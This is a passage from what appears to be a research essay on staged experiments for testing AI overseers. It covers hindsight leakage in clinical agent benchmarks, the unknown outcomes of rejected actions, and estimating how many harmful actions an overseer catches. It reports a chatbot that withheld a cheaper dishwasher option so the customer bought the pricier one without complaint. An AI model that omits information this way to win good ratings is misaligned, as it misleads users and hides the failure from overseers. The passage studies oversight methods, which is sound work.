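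MONA restricts only the agent's reward. An experimenter can still score an overseer's first verdict against the final outcome, as long as the agent can't distort the outcome and isn't trained on the scores.

### Hindsight in the opening stage

A staged experiment fails if the first stage already contains information from the last. Forecasting backtests use date filters to prevent this, and medical benchmarks have a similar problem. In these benchmarks, an AI agent reads about a patient, orders tests, sees the results and makes a diagnosis. The cases come from real hospital records, and developers often take the opening description from notes a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. If the agent orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator generates a result, often with access to the diagnosis.

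In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured both possible leaks using 27,489 emergency admissions. Telling the simulator the diagnosis barely helped a classifier identify it from simulated laboratory results, raising accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The opening description mattered much more. Four language models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients:

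| Opening description | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of what was known on arrival | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps unchanged, because other words also point to the answer. For example, "melena" means black stools, which suggest bleeding in the digestive tract. Six agents that could order tests also scored an average of 7.2 points higher with the benchmark-style summaries, though their ranking hardly changed.

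These gaps are upper bounds on the effect of hindsight. The records don't include an emergency doctor's notes from the patient's arrival, so some of the extra information may be things the patient could have told a doctor at the time.

Zhu and colleagues found this large effect in an unplanned analysis, after their first six main tests had failed. They had written down a hypothesis and a criterion for success before each of those tests. Five concerned the simulator. The sixth concerned the summaries, but it compared probabilities from two classifiers whose scales didn't match, which hid a 13.4-point gain in accuracy. After finding the effect, they registered a replication on 1,091 other patients, which succeeded with gaps of 11.1 points for the summaries and 18.1 for the discharge histories. Those patients came from the same hospital's records, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

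The simulators lost some of the diagnostic information in real laboratory results. Those that used a general language model with instructions kept only 16% to 62% of it, depending on the model and the measure. Models trained on hospital records kept 70% to 84%. In a staged experiment, this loss could make overseers seem to need more evidence than they would in practice.

In an unplanned analysis of 175 cases where laboratory results matter most, one agent was right 4 percentage points more often when the simulator had the full record and the diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint, so simulators may still inflate some agents' scores.

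### The outcome of a rejected action

Outside a simulation, nobody learns what a rejected action would have done, and the same is true of conditional forecasting questions. In the RLHS study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. Their utility was 0 whether they had turned down a good product or a bad one.

Even buyers didn't learn about the products they had passed over, and a chatbot can exploit this. Liang and colleagues report a failure involving a simulated customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so the customer had no reason to complain from what they saw. Oracle hindsight could have exposed the omission by revealing the cheaper dishwasher.

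Knowing how the rejected option would have turned out can also bias a judgment. In another of their experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. Ratings were about five points higher when the rejected option would have turned out badly, although nobody could have known this in advance. Judges should therefore give their first verdict before they learn the outcome of either option.

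Software experiments largely avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because the experimenter can run hidden tests on patches that the overseer rejected. For actions with effects outside a container, the experimenter can either use a simulator or carry out a random sample of the rejected actions.

Suppose an overseer accepts 800 of 1,000 actions, and 40 of those 800 cause harm. The catch rate could be anything from 0%, if all 200 rejected actions were harmless, to 83%, if all of them were harmful. Suppose the experimenter then carries out 20 randomly chosen rejected actions, and eight cause harm. This suggests that about 80 of the 200 were harmful and 120 were not. The estimated catch rate is then 80/120, or 67%, and the over-rejection rate is 120/880, or 14%. With a sample of only 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate still runs from about 52% to 75%.

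A random sample needs no simulator, but it means deliberately carrying out actions that an overseer considered harmful, which is acceptable only if the possible damage is small or easy to undo. For the actions where oversight matters most, the experimenter has to use a simulation and test how closely it matches reality.
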